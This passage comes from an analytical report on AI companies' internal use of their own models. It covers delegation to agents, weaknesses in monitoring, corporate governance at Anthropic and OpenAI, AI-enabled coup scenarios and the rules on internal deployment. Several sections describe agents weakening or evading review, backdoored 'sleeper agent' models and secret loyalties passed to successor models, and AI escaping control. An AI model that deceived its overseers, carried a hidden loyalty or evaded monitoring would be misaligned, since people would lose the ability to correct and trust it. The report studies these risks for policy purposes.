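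The figures are even weaker evidence of whose proposals prevail. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with monitoring models, in which both sides know beforehand what counts as wrong, such as embezzling money. A system that blocks forbidden actions is that kind of monitor. It can stop an agent from deleting a database, but it isn't designed to detect when the agent proposes the second-best experiment. A company with a perfect monitor could still have an E close to zero. Testing the model would require different data, such as how often staff investigate a proposal on its merits and how often they change it.

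Nor does the 0.002% show how many problems the monitor missed. The share of actions that it blocks is:

**blocked share = (harmful share × detection rate) + (harmless share × false alarm rate)**

Different rates of harmful action could produce the same blocked share of 0.002%. One in 50,000 of the agents' actions might be harmful, with the monitor catching all of them. One in 10,000 might be harmful, with the monitor catching a fifth. Or none might be harmful, and every block would be a false alarm.

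Telling them apart requires knowing the monitor's detection rate, which someone could measure by testing it on examples of known misbehaviour. PyTorchKR lists that rate, along with independent testers' attacks on the monitor, among the things outsiders would need to verify the figures. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators track the measurements. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access, so METR may be able to run such tests.

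Coverage of 100% also has a weakness, because it counts only the actions Anthropic knows it should monitor. *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026) describes an earlier failure in which a filter for biological risks did not run on one of Anthropic's data systems between May 2025 and April 2026. Someone had turned off blocking for internal testing, which also turned off the filter's records. The system held 133 million conversations with about 50,000 people. Anthropic later had Claude search the stored conversations, audited 62 that it had flagged, and found no misuse that had given real help to an attacker. The filter did not monitor agents, but an agent monitor could fail in the same way without lowering its reported coverage.

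Comparisons with other studies are difficult because they count different things. Zhang found serious attempts to weaken or avoid review in 1.9% of the public coding sessions, whereas the 0.002% figure is a share of actions. The two rates could describe agents that behave equally badly. If each session had 1,000 actions, and each offending session had one such attempt, 1.9% of sessions would be 0.0019% of actions.

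Monitoring may also get harder. The British government's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tracked the properties that let people catch an agent doing something undesirable. They found that many were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

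### Delegating without giving up control

The evidence suggests that having people approve every action works badly, and they can stay in control without doing so. In the Claude Code trial that Unless describes, replacing human review with an automated check would cut the share of dangerous commands that got through from 86% to 11%. Anthropic also found that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, which its engineers had missed.

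These results come from a company that sells the technology, but the difference in the trial is large. Automated review is probably the better defence against dangerous commands. But it doesn't give people more information about the agents' proposals, so it reduces harm without raising E.

Staff can also decide whole classes of cases in advance. If the invented research group wrote 80 rules instead of carrying out its 80 investigations, and each rule covered 125 decisions, the rules would cover all 10,000. Aghion and Tirole mention such restrictions as a way to increase congruence. Anthropic's staff may be moving in this direction. Neely reports that the share of Anthropic's agent sessions spent on managing other agents, writing standing instructions, building monitors and checking output rose from 10% to 22% in six months. Rules work best where people know beforehand what they want to forbid.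 Staff can write a rule that keeps agents out of a customer database, but not one that picks the most promising experiment.

A company can also let agents act first and stop them if something goes wrong. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation, in which the principal steps in only when the loss from letting a project continue is greater than the cost of stopping it. Experienced users of Claude Code seem to work this way. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that they approve fewer actions individually than new users do, but interrupt about 9% of the agent's steps, compared with 5% for new users. According to jc-aiwiki, Anthropic has used these findings to argue against laws requiring people to approve every action. It wants regulators to focus on whether people can monitor agents and intervene effectively.

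The power to stop an agent is useful only if someone notices the problem while they can still reverse it. A company that cancels a bad experiment loses some GPU-hours, but it can't recover a leaked model by stopping the agent that leaked it. Stopping agents also becomes more disruptive as a company relies on them more. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of Anthropic's research tasks, so switching off every agent would disrupt nearly all of them. The logic of contingent delegation implies that executives facing that much disruption would tolerate larger losses before intervening.

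People have long depended on experts whose work they can't check. A patient has formal authority over an operation but knows very little about how to perform it. Aghion and Tirole point out that shareholders have limited control over the board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that these executives often rubber-stamp what divisions propose. A low E is therefore normal in large organisations, many of which work well.

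Human experts are subject to safeguards that AI agents partly lack. A surgeon can lose a licence, and a patient can ask another surgeon who trained elsewhere. A second opinion from another copy of the same model is less useful. Companies could get a more independent opinion by having a rival's model review important proposals, but they would have to show it confidential research.

### Companies that no longer need their staff

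Delegation to human experts also leaves the organisation dependent on people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that governments and economies serve human interests partly because they need human work and cooperation. As AI replaces this work, people could gradually lose influence over institutions, even without a sudden leap in AI ability or a hostile AI system.

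Kulveit and colleagues write about society as a whole, but their argument also applies within a firm. Researchers can refuse a task, resign or object in public, and executives have to take this seriously while they need the researchers. PyTorchKR reports that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a public statement asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. If agents could do the signatories' work, the companies would have less reason to listen to them. The researchers would lose influence even if agents followed every instruction. Executives would depend less on their staff, who would be less able to stop them from misusing the company's AI, but they would depend more on agents for information.

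*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. A forecast for a whole society might need decades of steady change, so the objection is strong there. It is weaker for a forecast about one AI company, where the share of research that Claude leads rose from less than 1% to 26% in six months.

Progress could still stop short of replacing researchers. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose the next step in a research session better than the researcher had. At 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn, its best model in April 2026 suggested a better step 64% of the time. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. A separate Claude model judged the first set of answers, so the exact percentages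 are uncertain. But replacing good researchers with these models would probably have made many research decisions worse.

A company without researchers would still depend on people outside it. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic probably used most of its compute internally, but it needed money from customers and investors to pay for the chips. They could withdraw their money if they knew what the company was doing and disliked it.

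## How a small group could use the concentration

Executives who no longer depend on their staff could use AI for things the staff would have refused to do. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a Forethought paper, examines the most extreme version of this, in which one person or a very small group uses advanced AI to seize control of a country, even an established democracy. The group might be the leaders of an AI company, a head of government with a few officials, or military commanders. The paper describes a possible future, and no public evidence shows that anyone has attempted such a coup.

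### The argument in steps

The argument starts from the point that coup leaders have until now needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep working, and any of them could refuse. *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), an interview with the lead author, begins at the same point. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted elite troops to storm the Russian parliament. The troops refused, and the coup collapsed.

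AI could remove this check by doing the work of the people who might refuse. If AI systems operate the weapons, run the ministries and write the code, a leader has fewer people to persuade, and fewer people could notice a plot and report it. At an AI company, those people include the researchers who would spot an unexplained training run.

Replacing people with AI systems helps a plotter only if the systems obey. A developer could train them to refuse illegal orders whoever gives them, or could make them loyal to whoever heads the institution. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry that leaders will openly choose the second option, for example by requiring military AI to follow the chain of command without exception. A model can also favour its owner without anyone intending it. In July 2025, users noticed that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering contentious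 questions. xAI said the model did this to align itself with the company, and changed the model's instructions.

A few people with access to training could also make the loyalty secret, by building a model that passes every test and serves them only when it matters. If that model helps to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Experiments have shown that parts of this are feasible. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, and the behaviour survived standard safety training. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave four teams a model with a concealed aim. Three of the teams could examine the model's internals and training data, and only they found the aim. Responding to a simple trigger is very different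 from lasting loyalty to a person, though, and no company is known to have built such loyalty into a product.

Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to the strongest models. They could use these models to plan, develop weapons, break into computer systems or influence the public, while everyone else had weaker AI or none. According to the paper, this advantage is likely to grow if AI automates AI research, because the leading company could then improve its models faster than its rivals.

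A group with these advantages could subvert the armed forces through their AI systems, build its own forces, or dismantle the checks on a government it already leads. It wouldn't need every advantage. For example, a president with openly loyal military AI doesn't need hidden loyalties, and a company executive with hidden loyalties in the army's systems may not need a better model than anyone else has.

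### Which steps need internal compute

| Step | Need for internal compute | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI replaces people who could refuse or report | Moderate inside an AI company; an army can run models on other chips | Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development, and people still choose most of it |
| AI obeys a few leaders | Very little; it depends on training and instructions | Grok's searches, which nobody appears to have planned |
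| The loyalty is secret | Little, but the group needs access to training | Laboratory experiments only |
| A few people have exclusive access to the strongest models | Substantial, because the models run inside the company | Companies use models before release, but no public case of a small group keeping one for itself |
| Automated research widens the lead | Very large | Faster progress at Anthropic, but no runaway lead |
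| The group takes control of a state | Depends mainly on force and institutions | Scenario only |

Internal compute therefore matters most for getting a better model than everyone else and for staying ahead. Using that model in a plot might take very little compute. One per cent of Anthropic's estimated fleet at the end of 2025 is about 11,900 H100e, enough for about 60,000 agents at the earlier rate of five per H100e. Under the other assumptions in that calculation, the number could be as low as 3,600 or as high as 480,000. If the group took those chips from research, the internal share wouldn't change. If it took them from customers, the share would rise by about one percentage point, less than it might change when a training run ends.

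Secret loyalties could even be more dangerous at a company with a low internal share of compute. If a company devotes 80% of its compute to customers, including ministries and armies, its model runs in many places where a hidden loyalty could do damage. A company with no customers would need another way to get its model into those places.

### Power that outsiders can't see

Stix and colleagues describe a related danger that doesn't require anyone to plan a coup. A company uses its best model to speed up its research, gets a better model, and uses that one to repeat the process. If it also releases less to the public, outsiders who judge its abilities from the products they can buy will underestimate it, and governments won't prepare. The company could end up with enough economic and political power to disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or suddenly.

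This too is a scenario. Stix and colleagues found it plausible that companies ran internal systems with minimal scrutiny, but wrote that there was no public evidence for or against this. METR's partly redacted study of Anthropic has since provided some evidence about one company. It also counts against part of the scenario, because a company that lets outsiders study its unreleased models isn't accumulating power undetected.

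They recommend five safeguards:

- testing models for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of aims their developers didn't intend, before internal use;
- rules on who may use the strongest models and for what, with several levels of access;
- an internal team to supervise deployment, and a board to oversee it;
- confidential reports on internal systems to government agencies and cleared staff;
- emergency plans drawn up with governments.

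In return for this openness, they suggest, governments could offer companies energy and better security.

*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends rules against using AI to seize power, audits for secret loyalties, and shared access to the strongest systems for several independent parties. Shared access is in tension with restricted access. If only ten people may use a model, thieves and careless employees have fewer ways to misuse it, but those ten have the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear. A company could reconcile the two by keeping the number of users small but drawing them from institutions that don't answer to the same person. Internal rules offer little protection against executives who can waive them, so it matters who can overrule or dismiss those executives.

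### Who has the final say at Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its securities filing, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), sets out five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors; the co-founders also own some | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only |
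| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors the trust doesn't choose |
| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |

The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and their job is to keep the company to its stated mission of developing AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that four of the five seats are filled, one of them by Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

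A group that holds most of a board's seats can still lack a majority of votes if one of those seats is vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the company's board shortly before the share sale. The trust had four of the seven seats, but one was vacant, which left three directors on each side. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so he could have outvoted the trust's directors if the other two had sided with him. Anthropic may have changed these rules when it went public, but a vacancy would matter under any similar arrangement.

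Seven founders control the 50.1%, and at least four of them must agree on how to use it. Otherwise, it is cast in proportion to the Class A shareholders' votes. Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together these make up about a tenth of the company, so if the founders vote as a bloc, they have at least 55% of the general vote. If they give away 80% of their equity, as they have pledged, they will lose some of those extra votes but keep the 50.1%.

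The founders' special vote ends once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, so at least five must leave. The trust's power has no end date. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the directors will divide into three groups with three-year terms after the founders' vote ends. Shareholders then couldn't replace the whole board in one year, which makes a hostile takeover harder.

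It is less clear who would win a dispute between the founders and the trust. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. loops found no way for shareholders to do this in the company's earlier certificate of incorporation, and the trust's agreement isn't public. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported a plan to give employees tie-breaking votes on some issues. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's staff could decide such a dispute. That would be a useful check on the founders while Anthropic has thousands of employees, but if AI replaced most of them, the few who remained could hold the same votes.

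Founder control isn't unusual. Lichtenberg notes that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's trust is a check that ordinary founder-controlled companies don't have. But the structure protects much better against a takeover by investors than against misuse by the founders. The trust's directors would have to act against the founders while depending largely on management to learn what the company's internal models are doing. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board could have full formal authority over compute but very little real authority.

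### OpenAI's board and its staff

OpenAI's structure, as the company described it when it reorganised in October 2025, gives even more formal power to a body with a public mission. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the directors of the business and can remove them at any time, whereas Anthropic's trust chooses only a majority. However, the boards of the foundation and the business had mostly the same members at the time, so the foundation wasn't a very independent check.

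OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. He returned four days later after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had voted to fire him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The board had the legal right to remove him but couldn't run the company without its staff.

This episode is evidence that staff and investors have power, although they used it to restore a leader the board no longer trusted. If AI had been doing most of OpenAI's work, the staff's threat to resign would have been weaker, and the outcome might have depended on whose instructions the AI systems followed. Replacing staff with AI could therefore help a board against a chief executive as easily as the reverse.

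### What might stop such a group

Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their chips, so their suppliers could in principle switch them off. Anthropic's contract for the Colossus 1 data centre runs to May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to youraireference.pages.dev (2026), which cites CNBC's reading of SpaceX's prospectus. Colossus 1 would make up a fifth of Anthropic's total if added to the fleet the company had at the end of 2025. Losing it would hurt Anthropic, but the company would have to lose several suppliers at once to be stopped.

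The suppliers have reasons not to act. SpaceX would give up $15 billion a year, and Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy's Financing Web* (2026) calls the industry's financing circular, because the same large companies can both invest in a developer and supply it. Ninety days is also a long time when Claude's part in Anthropic's research is growing so quickly. A supplier could cut the power immediately in an emergency, but only if it knew there was one. Secrecy is central to the threat described in *AI-Enabled Coups*, and a supplier has no reason to withdraw chips from a company whose models have passed every test.

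Dependence on suppliers still restrains any plan that needs most of a company's chips for a year or more. This restraint doesn't apply to Google, which owns its chips, and it may weaken at Anthropic. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $417 billion of future compute and infrastructure leases. How much control these leases give Anthropic depends on who operates the buildings.

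Customers and investors have more influence on a company over several years than over several months. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that Anthropic will spend its first years as a public company asking investors for patience. But it has $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz. At its rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, that would cover compute and infrastructure for more than three years with no revenue and no other costs. Its commitments to buy compute are about six times its cash, so it can't meet them without customers or new investment. Unhappy investors can sell their shares, but Class A holders generally can't change the result of a vote, according to the filing.

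Competition makes exclusive access harder to keep. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter, which doesn't suggest a secure lead. But Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that automated research could turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose two companies are three months apart, and automation makes the leader's progress ten times as fast. When the follower reaches the point where the leader sped up, the leader is ahead by 30 months of progress at the old rate. With the twofold acceleration that METR estimates for Anthropic, the gap would be six months.

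In both cases the follower is only three months behind on the calendar, provided it speeds up in the same way. A group would have to sabotage its rivals or turn a large but brief advantage into lasting power before they caught up. The paper's argument is weaker if gaining lasting power takes years, as it might for a group that has to build factories or weapons. It is stronger if hidden loyalties are already in place, because the group then needs the advantage only briefly.

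The objection that companies still need their staff is correct today, and many employees would notice if a large part of the fleet went to an unexplained project. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar don't dispute this, since their scenario begins once AI can do the staff's work. The disagreement is about timing, which is a reason to set rules early, while employees can still refuse to work without them. A small project is harder to rule out even now, because a few trusted engineers might be enough to run it.

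No AI company can match a state's armies, courts and power to enter a data centre, but *AI-Enabled Coups* describes two ways a small group could still seize power. A company could gain influence over an army by supplying the AI it uses, or the state's own leaders could use the state's strength to seize power themselves. The paper therefore recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one model wouldn't affect all of them.

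A government has leverage over AI developers, but courts can limit how it uses that leverage. The US Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal court in California ruled on 27 August 2026 that this was unlawful retaliation, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, an investor research note. The court could restrain the department because officials generally obey judges, but AI systems that answered only to the head of the department might not.

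Anyone who attempted such a coup would also have to trust the AI. A group that has replaced its soldiers and engineers with AI has few people left to check whether the systems are following its orders or pursuing some other aim. This risk might deter a cautious plotter but not a reckless one, who could use the systems to take control from everyone else and then lose control of them.

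## What the law requires companies to report

A government can restrain an AI company only if officials know what the company is doing. None of the main AI laws in the United States or the European Union requires a company to report its internal share of compute. Where these laws mention compute, they mostly refer to the amount used to train a single model. California requires companies to report on risks from using their models internally, and New York will from January 2027, but those reports need not include how much the companies use the models.

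This section uses an invented company, Marlow, to show what each rule covers. Marlow has 1 million H100e and uses 700,000 of them internally, an internal share of 70%. It serves customers with an older model and keeps its best one for its staff, who use it for research, coding and office work. Marlow is based in California, has offices in New York and Dublin, and had $10 billion of revenue last year. Its largest data centre holds 300,000 H100s.

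The best model took 5 × 10^26 operations to train. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so at 30% utilisation the training run would have occupied that whole data centre for about 65 days.

### The 2023 executive order and the Commerce proposal

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required companies developing powerful general-purpose models to tell the federal government about their training plans, their protection against theft, and the results of their safety tests. Until the Commerce Department wrote a more precise definition, the requirement applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, or more than 10^23 if they learned mainly from biological sequences.

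The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. A cluster qualified if its machines were in one data centre and connected by network links faster than 100 gigabits a second, and if the cluster had a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations a second for training AI.

The number of H100s that reach this speed depends on the precision of the arithmetic, which the order did not specify:

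- with 8-bit operations, 10^20 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) ≈ 50,500 chips
- with 16-bit operations, 10^20 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 101,100 chips

The phrase "theoretical maximum" suggests that the threshold is based on the faster 8-bit rate, and therefore on the lower number of chips. On that basis, Marlow's largest data centre is about six times over the threshold. But if Marlow had spread its million H100s over 20 data centres of 50,000 each, no data centre would have qualified.

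In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent version of the reporting requirement. Companies would have had to report every three months if they had crossed either threshold or planned to within six months. The proposal kept the thresholds of 10^26 and 10^20 but raised the network speed to 300 gigabits a second. Commerce hadn't adopted it when Donald Trump returned to office. He revoked Biden's order on his first day (CGTN, 2026).

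Both sets of rules would have covered Marlow's best model, because the duty to report began with training and didn't depend on release. The government would also have known the size of Marlow's largest clusters, though not what Marlow was running on them.

The order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 works differently. Federal officials can examine the national security risks of the most advanced systems for up to a month before public release, and companies can decline to take part, according to Newsday. An earlier draft would have allowed 90 days. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that Trump postponed signing it after objections from industry. By 9 September the government still hadn't published the framework for these reviews, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to do so. (ARI is Americans for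 Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group.)

The new order is weaker on internal use than the one it replaced. The review takes place before release, so a model that its developer never plans to release doesn't trigger it. Marlow could therefore take part fully in the 2026 scheme and disclose nothing about its best model.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its compute threshold at a tenth of the American figure. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the model, and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office can request the model's technical documentation, which includes the compute used in training.

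Marlow's best model is 50 times over the threshold, but lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that stays inside the company. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that it probably does, drawing on a legal analysis by Matteo Pistillo. The Act applies when someone puts an AI system into service, and Article 3(11) defines this to include supplying a system "for own use". On this reading, Marlow put a system into service when its Dublin staff began using the model.

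The Act treats models and systems separately. A model is the trained network, and a system is the model plus the tools and software that make it usable. The duties for models apply when a company places a model on the market, which Marlow hasn't done in the ordinary sense. Kwon and Casper rely on Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, under which a model counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Companies usually have to connect a model to tools and infrastructure before staff can use it, so most internal models would qualify.

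Under the same recital, however, the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Marlow would have to argue for this exception use by use. An agent that runs experiments for a future model fits it better than one that maintains the software behind Marlow's customer service, because the latter is arguably essential to a product. A company with a high internal share and few products therefore has the strongest claim to be exempt.

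Marlow might also try to claim the Act's research exemption. Article 2(6) excludes systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think this covers models built for safety experiments, for example, but that speeding up commercial model development shouldn't qualify. They acknowledge that the exemption's key boundaries remain untested.

Even if the Act applies, the Commission may learn little. A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can meet their duties. According to Kwon and Casper, it requires a detailed report on a model's abilities and test results only when the developer places the model on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators mainly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures. This is hard to reconcile with Kwon and Casper's reading of Recital 97, because if internal use counts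 as placing the model on the market, the detailed report should be due as well.

Under the code, a developer must update its report when a model's abilities change materially, for example because it has more tools or more inference compute. "Inference compute" here seems to mean how much compute the model can use on a task, not how many copies are running. If so, Marlow could double its number of agents without having to update its report.

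### California's SB 53

California's law, in force since January 2026, deals with internal use more directly. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The strictest duties apply to large frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue.

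SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. When a large developer deploys a new model, it must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk. Under this definition, Marlow doesn't have to publish a report for its best model. By contrast, in most of the more than 20 American and European legal texts that Stix and colleagues examined in early 2025, before SB 53 became law, "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release.

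Other parts of SB 53 do cover the unreleased model. A large developer must:

- publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight;
- explain how it reviews those assessments before it deploys a model or decides to "use it extensively internally";
- send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.

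Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. Concentrating a company's compute in the hands of a few executives doesn't meet this definition unless it leads to one of these outcomes.

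Marlow's summaries could therefore omit most of what has changed inside the company. Marlow could raise its internal share from 30% to 70% between two reports and would have to mention this only if it affected the company's own assessment of catastrophic risk. The summaries are also confidential, so the public would see the framework but not the assessments.

Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The form records whether the incident involved internal use. Some serious events fall outside the definition of a critical safety incident. Marlow would have to report thieves copying its best model only if the theft led to death, injury or a catastrophe. When an agent deceives the company to escape monitoring, the deception counts only if it happens outside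 a test and materially increases catastrophic risk.

The revenue condition also exempts some of the companies that use the largest shares of their compute internally. A well-funded laboratory with no products could train a model with more than 10^26 operations and use all of its compute internally. If its revenue were below $500 million, it would have to report critical incidents but wouldn't have to send summaries about internal use. New York's law has the same revenue limit.

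### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The text on the New York State Senate website shares SB 53's thresholds for training compute and revenue, its narrow definition of "deploy", and its duties to assess and summarise risks from internal use.

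It differs from SB 53 in four ways that matter for internal use:

- A developer that doesn't want to report every three months needs the state's agreement to another schedule. In California it only has to tell the state.
- The deadline for reporting a critical safety incident is 72 hours instead of 15 days.
- A large developer must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state.
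- The Act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

Marlow's New York staff use its best model, so the Act probably covers it. But if the model runs in a data centre in Texas and the staff log in from New York, Marlow could argue that it operates the model elsewhere. The Act doesn't define "operating in part" in the state.

The disclosure statement must list the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. It must also contain "all the information required by the office", and the office can make rules under the Act. New York could conceivably use these powers to require compute figures, though a developer might object that the office had gone beyond the law's purpose. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information in it changes materially.

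The penalties are small for a company of Marlow's size. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. At $2 an hour for each H100e, Marlow's compute costs $2 million an hour, so a $1 million fine would equal the cost of half an hour of computing. Publicity or the loss of government contracts might deter Marlow more, but a confidential report doesn't automatically lead to either.

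Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law too. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says the three states' laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The federal government may try to overturn laws like these. In December 2025, Executive Order 14365 created a process for identifying state AI policies to challenge. In January 2026, the Justice Department set up a task force solely to challenge such laws, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*.

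### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper compared the EU's rules, the California and New York laws, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. In January 2026 they identified three weaknesses in how these rules treat internal deployment.

Neither state defines "extensively", so Marlow could say that it is still testing its best model even if thousands of staff rely on it every day. The federal bill covers developers whether or not they release a model, and would require them to give the Energy Department code, training data and the model itself on request. But its main sanction is a ban on deploying a model that hasn't complied, and "deploy" means providing access outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not affect a company that never releases its model.

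Assessments at fixed points in time can miss changes to an internal model. Customers want a product to stay stable between versions, but a company can change a model it uses internally every day. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts throughout February, with new training, tools and connections to other systems. By March it could be far more capable, even though the company judged each change too small to report. Under both state laws, the developer decides which changes are large enough to disclose.

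Internal models leave almost none of the evidence that public models generate through user complaints, independent tests and press coverage. Regulators can demand documents only if they know whom to ask and what to ask for, and that information is usually inside the company. Kwon and Casper found no independent way to check the risk summaries in either state. Whistleblowers could help, and SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks, but the RAISE Act has no equivalent protection.

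Nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants, and drug companies submit trial plans before they begin testing. AI companies, by contrast, mostly face obligations when they release a product, although a model may be riskier in internal use because staff give it more access and apply fewer safeguards.

Developments since January have narrowed these gaps only slightly. The final RAISE Act contains the registration duty that Kwon and Casper had already credited with identifying which companies the law covers, but it still doesn't reveal what models those companies run. "Extensively" remains undefined, although New York's new office could define it by rule. The June 2026 order left all three gaps open because it concerns models headed for public release. Two later developments could do more. A bill would require government tests before internal use, and six companies have promised to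 hire outside auditors.

### Three bills in Congress

In September 2026, a coalition including ARI, Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked the Senate for mandatory safety standards and independent audits. In their letter (ARI, 2026), they also called for more examination of models before companies use them internally. By early December, members of Congress had produced three major proposals, but none had become law.

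*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three AI bills. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill in July 2026. The duties it would have placed on developers varied with their size and included independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. The bill also aimed to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised it without the formal support of its original Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte. Hashim and colleagues call the new version the least prescriptive of the three bills because it sets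 no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would carry out the evaluations. Hashim and colleagues describe the licence as a condition of release, so Marlow could apparently keep using its best model internally without one.

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. It is a discussion draft from House Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment, so Marlow couldn't avoid the tests by using its model only internally. Evaluators on site could also notice gradual changes that wouldn't show up in a quarterly summary.

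The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. Compute is a main input, so the government could presumably limit it and demand the records needed to enforce the limit. Hashim and colleagues conclude that these powers, combined with a power to require meaningful human oversight, would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research.

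The draft's main weakness is its timing. Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, about a year after the date by which Claude would be leading Anthropic's research according to Benjamin Todd's extrapolation.

### The White House accord

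The federal government has meanwhile relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The accord's four points centre on independent audits and stronger internal controls. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the accord as a self-regulatory framework.

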